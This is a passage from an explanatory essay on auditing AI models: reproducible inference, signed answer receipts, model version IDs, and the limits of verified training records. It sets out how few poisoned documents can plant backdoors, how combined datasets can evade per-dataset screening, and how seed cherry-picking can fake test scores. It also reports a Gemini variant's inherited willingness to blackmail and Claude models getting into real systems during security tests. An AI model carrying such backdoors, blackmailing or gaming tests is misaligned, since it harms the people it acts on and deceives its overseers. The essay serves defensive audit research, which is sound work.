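But some programs for running models with compressed whole-number weights gave results that varied from run to run, because they use atomic additions. One large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, wasn't repeatable for this reason. On the H100's generation of chips, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses secret kernels for texts shorter than about 250 tokens, and the imitation doesn't cover these kernels. The imitation also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers, though Cankaya expects both to be possible. Repeat runs of several mixture-of-experts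 models on the same GPUs did match exactly.

The slow imitation is practical because the checker needs only a random sample, as with training steps. If one logged answer in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya's figures suggest those checks would take around 30 server processors running for a day, allowing for a tenfold slowdown from the imitation. Sampling works well against a company that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because it has to do so often, but would almost certainly miss a single answer altered for one customer.

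A log is useful only if it records the answers that customers really received. EigenAI, a commercial service that Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe, deals with this by issuing receipts. The company running the model signs the hashes of each request and answer, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then repeats the calculation inside secure hardware and compares the bytes, and if they don't match, the company loses some or all of a deposit. If cheating would earn G, the deposit at stake is S and the chance of a challenge is c, cheating doesn't pay when

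(1 − c)G < cS

If a company would gain $1,000 by cheating and lose a $99,000 deposit if caught, a challenge rate just above 1% is enough to make cheating unprofitable. This calculation works for ordinary fraud, but it is hard to estimate in dollars what a company might gain by hiding a dangerous change to its model.

EigenAI requires a single type of GPU and fixed software versions. Under those conditions, all 10,000 runs of 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines gave matching hashes. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100. The system's repeatable matrix kernels run at 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's. Faulty memory caused some mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction. These results come from the vendor. The committee's verdict is reliable only if members holding at least two-thirds of the deposits are honest.

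All these recomputation methods require the checker to have the weights. For a closed model, an auditor would have to run the check on the lab's premises or in secure hardware, and customers would have to trust the auditor's report. But a customer with a signed receipt could ask the auditor to check a particular answer, and the lab couldn't deny having sent it.

### Connecting the product to its safety tests

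A receipt links an answer to a model, but someone still has to link that model to its published evaluation. One proposal combines a published hash for every deployed version, a complete record of the safety tests made inside secure hardware, and a sealed copy of the model that outsiders can examine later.

The published hash would have to cover more than the weights, or Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would look the same. A developer could combine three hashes and publish each of them as well as the total:

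ID = H( H(weights) ∥ H(settings) ∥ H(safeguards) )

The safeguards would include the system prompt, the filters, the rules for switching models, and the hash of any fallback model. If every answer came with the ID, the election testers could have compared the IDs from the developer interface and the website. The ID would still be the company's own statement, and a dishonest company could attach an old ID to a new model. Outsiders would need to check it by recomputing a sample of answers or by relying on secure hardware.

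Proprietary operating systems offer a partial precedent. Microsoft and Apple sign the files of Windows and macOS, so users can confirm that they have a genuine copy of a particular version. But outsiders normally can't reproduce the builds to check them, because most of the source code is secret. A published model hash would similarly identify a version without showing how the company made it.

With an ID like this, users could tell how far an old evaluation still applies. Suppose evaluators tested a model in October, and by December only the safeguards hash has changed. What they learned about the model without its safeguards still holds, and they need to repeat only the tests of the complete product. If the weights hash has changed too, they would have to test everything again or explain why the change doesn't matter. The ID would also help investigators establish which version was running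 when something went wrong.

Secure hardware would record the tests by signing every prompt and answer along with the model's hash, so the developer couldn't quietly leave out the bad answers. The developer could still run all the tests ten times and publish the best result, unless it had to announce each run in advance. Current secure hardware also handles large models poorly. Until it improves, the developer could seal the transcripts and let an auditor recompute a sample.

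The sealed copy would go to an escrow agent, an independent party that keeps it secret until an agreed condition is met. The condition might be that publicly available models have become at least as capable in every area of risk the developer tracks, so that releasing the old model would add little danger. Once it is released, anyone could check its hash and replay the safety tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the sealed model gave particular answers, though they are still too slow to use for more than a few answers.

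The public might have to wait years for the release, and until then the escrow agent would hold files that thieves and foreign governments want. The agent would also need the serving software, the filters and any fallback model, because the weights alone wouldn't be enough to reproduce the tests. The original GPUs might be hard to find by then, but a program like Cankaya's could stand in for them if somebody extended it to models of that size and type.

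## What could still be unsafe about a model whose training was fully verified?

Suppose an auditor has replayed every step of Heron 2's training, matched every hash, and confirmed that Larkfield, the imaginary company behind it, serves exactly those weights. The auditor has then established that

w_N = T(… T(T(w_0, b_1), b_2) …, b_N)

where w_0 is the set of starting weights, b_1 to b_N are the batches of data and T is one training step. A safety claim concerns something else. If f(w_N, x) is the finished model's answer to a prompt x, the claim is that f(w_N, x) will be acceptable for every x that people are likely to send, including prompts that nobody has tried. To get from the first statement to the second, the auditor would need a theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its training, and nobody has one. Xia and colleagues are careful about this when they describe ReplayAudit. A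 passed audit means that the checked steps agree with the sealed record, not that the finished model is any good.

### Harmful data that the trainer declared

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests usually miss it. An outsider can try to plant one by publishing documents on the web for the company's crawler to copy. The company then commits to those documents in good faith, and every replay matches, just as a rebuild of the corrupted xz package would have.

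Earlier research assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data. At 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, or about 150,000 books, which few attackers could slip into a training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest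 model's training tokens.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. Their fine-tuning experiments are more worrying. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

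The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training, and the earlier studies it cites disagree. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest model tested was about one-thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but nothing in the results suggests that size protects a model.

An auditor could search the committed dataset for the poisoned documents, but a random sample would almost certainly miss them. If the dataset held a billion documents, a sample of 30,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. The auditor would have to scan every document, and a program that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would produce a million false alarms. Even a clean scan wouldn't prove the data safe. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle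 Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

The auditor could instead fine-tune a small model on each suspicious dataset and see what it learns. That can mislead too, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told a model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and never to questions that didn't.

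Their explanation can be put as a small equation, in which each bracket is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it isn't:

German = a × (number task) + b × (the name Michael)

In the poisoned lists both brackets are always 1, so any a and b that sum to 1 fit the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then tends to link the German to the task, and a model that connects German with number lists will answer an ordinary question in English. The clean lists have the task without the name or the German, so a must be 0 and b must be 1.

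They found the same pattern with examples of cheating. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a task's criteria after an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary instruction didn't change, so a tester who used only ordinary instructions would have missed the increase.

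These experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the effect on the number lists vanished when the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. If the effect holds for larger models, an auditor who tests a company's datasets one by one could pass them all and still miss the backdoor they create together. The auditor would need to test the mixture the company actually used.

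ReplayAudit deliberately leaves harmful data of this kind out of its scope. That is a sensible division of labour as long as nobody takes a passed audit to mean that the data is safe.

### Work left out of the record

A training record can be accurate and still leave out something important. Suppose Larkfield's first attempt at Heron 2 produced a model that deceived its testers. The company started again with a new seed, got a model that passed, and published a complete record of the second run. A regulator would want to know about the first run, because it suggests that the recipe sometimes produces deceptive models and that the second model may just be better at passing tests.

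Compute accounting could expose a run of that size. It compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it declared, and an undeclared $100 million run would leave a gap as large as the declared run. It only works if inspectors know about all the chips, and it can't detect small jobs. Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 50,000 tokens, which may be enough to weaken its safeguards, takes about five minutes of H100 time at typical training speeds, too little to notice on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs.

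A company could also hide the early history of the model it delivers. Choi and colleagues simulated a trainer that declared the first half of one run and then switched to checkpoints from another, whose early data it never disclosed. At the switch, the weights moved much further between two checkpoints than usual, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of training on the documents declared for the first half. An auditor who replayed the stretch containing the switch would also get a mismatch.

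A model's history can also include other models, because developers often fine-tune a new model on answers written by an older one, known as the teacher. Removing bad examples from such data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. To find out why, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini had and other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. They compared Gemini's training with that of the open model Olmo and traced these two traits largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which examples carry the traits.

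So an auditor could read every fine-tuning example, find no blackmail, and approve a model that had inherited the tendency from its teacher. If the training record identified the teacher by its hash, the auditor would at least know which other model to test. Compute accounting would reveal a secretly trained teacher only if the company had trained it on declared machines during the period inspectors examined.

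A trainer can also make a subtler omission by trying several seeds and declaring only the run it likes best. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, so one dataset has about 4.3 billion permitted seeds.

How much this matters depends on the stage of training. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues, a new pretraining seed changed which attacks worked on a small model, while a new order of fine-tuning examples changed very little. The retries that alter a model most therefore also use the most compute, so compute accounting could expose them. Retries that use little compute can still produce a misleadingly good test score. Suppose a company fine-tunes 100 copies of a model, and every copy would give a harmful answer to 5% of all possible test questions. On a test with 1,000 questions, the best copy would score about 3.4% by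 luck alone. The company could publish that figure with a flawless training record. Testing the chosen copy again on new questions would bring the figure back to about 5%, and the tester wouldn't need the training record.

Drawing the seed from a public source of randomness after the trainer has committed to the data could stop the trainer from choosing among seeds. The trainer could still get a new seed by changing a comma in one document and committing again, so somebody would also have to count the commitments.

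| What the record leaves out | Could compute accounting expose it? | Could a seed commitment expose it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second full-size run | Yes, if inspectors know about all the chips | No | Staff who can speak freely |
| A short fine-tuning job on the released model | No, it is too small | No | An unbroken chain of hashes up to the weights that customers use |
| A teacher model's history | Only if the teacher was large and its training falls within the period examined | No | The teacher's hash and its own training record |
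| Other pretraining seeds | Yes, because each try costs a full run | It could prevent the choice, if the number comes from a public source and every commitment is on record | Publishing the results of abandoned runs |
| Other fine-tuning seeds | Probably not | It could prevent the choice, on the same conditions | A new test of the chosen model |

### Honest training with an unintended result

As far as anyone knows, nobody at Google intended to teach Gemini to blackmail people. A company can declare all of its training data, run every step correctly, leave nothing out, and still produce a model that behaves in ways the company didn't intend and hasn't noticed.

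Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what one company relies on when it argues that this hasn't happened. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of failure. A verified training record would bear directly on only two parts of the argument. One is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low. The other is that the training processes used were unlikely to have produced severe misalignment by accident, which Anthropic calls only "somewhat unlikely". Even a perfect record of those processes wouldn't settle the second claim, because nobody knows how to predict misalignment from a list of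 training steps.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than good safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

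If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the best evidence comes from testing what it can do, and a training record adds little. The judgement also goes out of date quickly, because the next model will be more capable. For example, METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for this review.

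Once models are too capable for their limits to be reassuring, safety claims will have to rely on evidence about what a model is inclined to do, and that evidence is weak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

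### What a true record makes possible

A training record could help with that last doubt. An auditor who has the real fine-tuning data and graders can check whether the company trained on the test questions or close imitations of them. A true record doesn't prove that a model is safe, but it gives people investigating the model's safety reliable evidence. Only some of their work requires repeating the training run exactly.

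An auditor can mostly search the training data without replaying the training exactly. If the company is honest, the auditor needs only the full dataset and a commitment that fixes its contents. Exact replay matters if the company might have committed to one dataset and trained on another. Searching also becomes more useful over time. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the model. If researchers discover a new kind of poison in 2028, an auditor could look for it in data from 2026, as long as the company had kept the data. An auditor could search old data for newly discovered biases too. Donaghy and colleagues note that some biases are hard or even impossible to detect until somebody examines the particular subject they affect.

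True checkpoints let researchers run experiments that would otherwise take too much compute. Souly and colleagues tested another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer values. They started halfway through the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights and ran as few as 100 further steps, varying how much poisoned data appeared, how often and how densely. Full pretraining runs for every combination would have taken far more compute. They needed the complete training state, but their results didn't have to match the original run bit for bit.

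Exact repetition is of limited help in such experiments. Suppose a researcher repeats a run without one document to find out whether that document caused a bad habit. With exact arithmetic, the two runs at first differ only in the missing document. But even a tiny difference grows during training, so removing the document would probably change the model in other ways too. If the habit disappeared, the researcher couldn't tell whether the document had caused it or the run had just turned out differently, and would still have to repeat both versions several times.

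An accurate training record also makes it easier to trace the cause when something goes wrong. Suppose testers find that a released model sabotages certain code, and the company has kept 1,000 checkpoints. With a binary search, they can find where the behaviour first appeared in about ten tests, provided it persisted once it appeared. They can then examine the data and graders used in that stretch of training. This requires saved weights and accurate logs. Exact replay would help if the testers suspected a faulty chip or altered logs.

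Engels and Nanda traced Gemini's traits to its teacher by comparing two training recipes and swapping parts of them, without repeating either run exactly. An investigation at Anthropic also shows how much logs and outside access can reveal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

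The fourth case could be found in existing transcripts, without replaying any training. The company discovered the gap in its own search because an outside group was about to read those transcripts. A company that keeps complete logs but shares them with no one would lose much of that benefit.

Exact repetition matters most for holding a company to what it has said, because the company may have a reason to lie. Suppose Larkfield says it removed every document about nerve agents, and in 2029 an auditor finds forty of them in the dataset Larkfield committed to. Larkfield can't claim that someone added them later, because that would have changed the hash. With only a commitment and a log, it could still say that it had committed to the wrong file and trained on a cleaner one. The auditor can rule that out if replaying the steps that used those forty documents produces Larkfield's own hashes.
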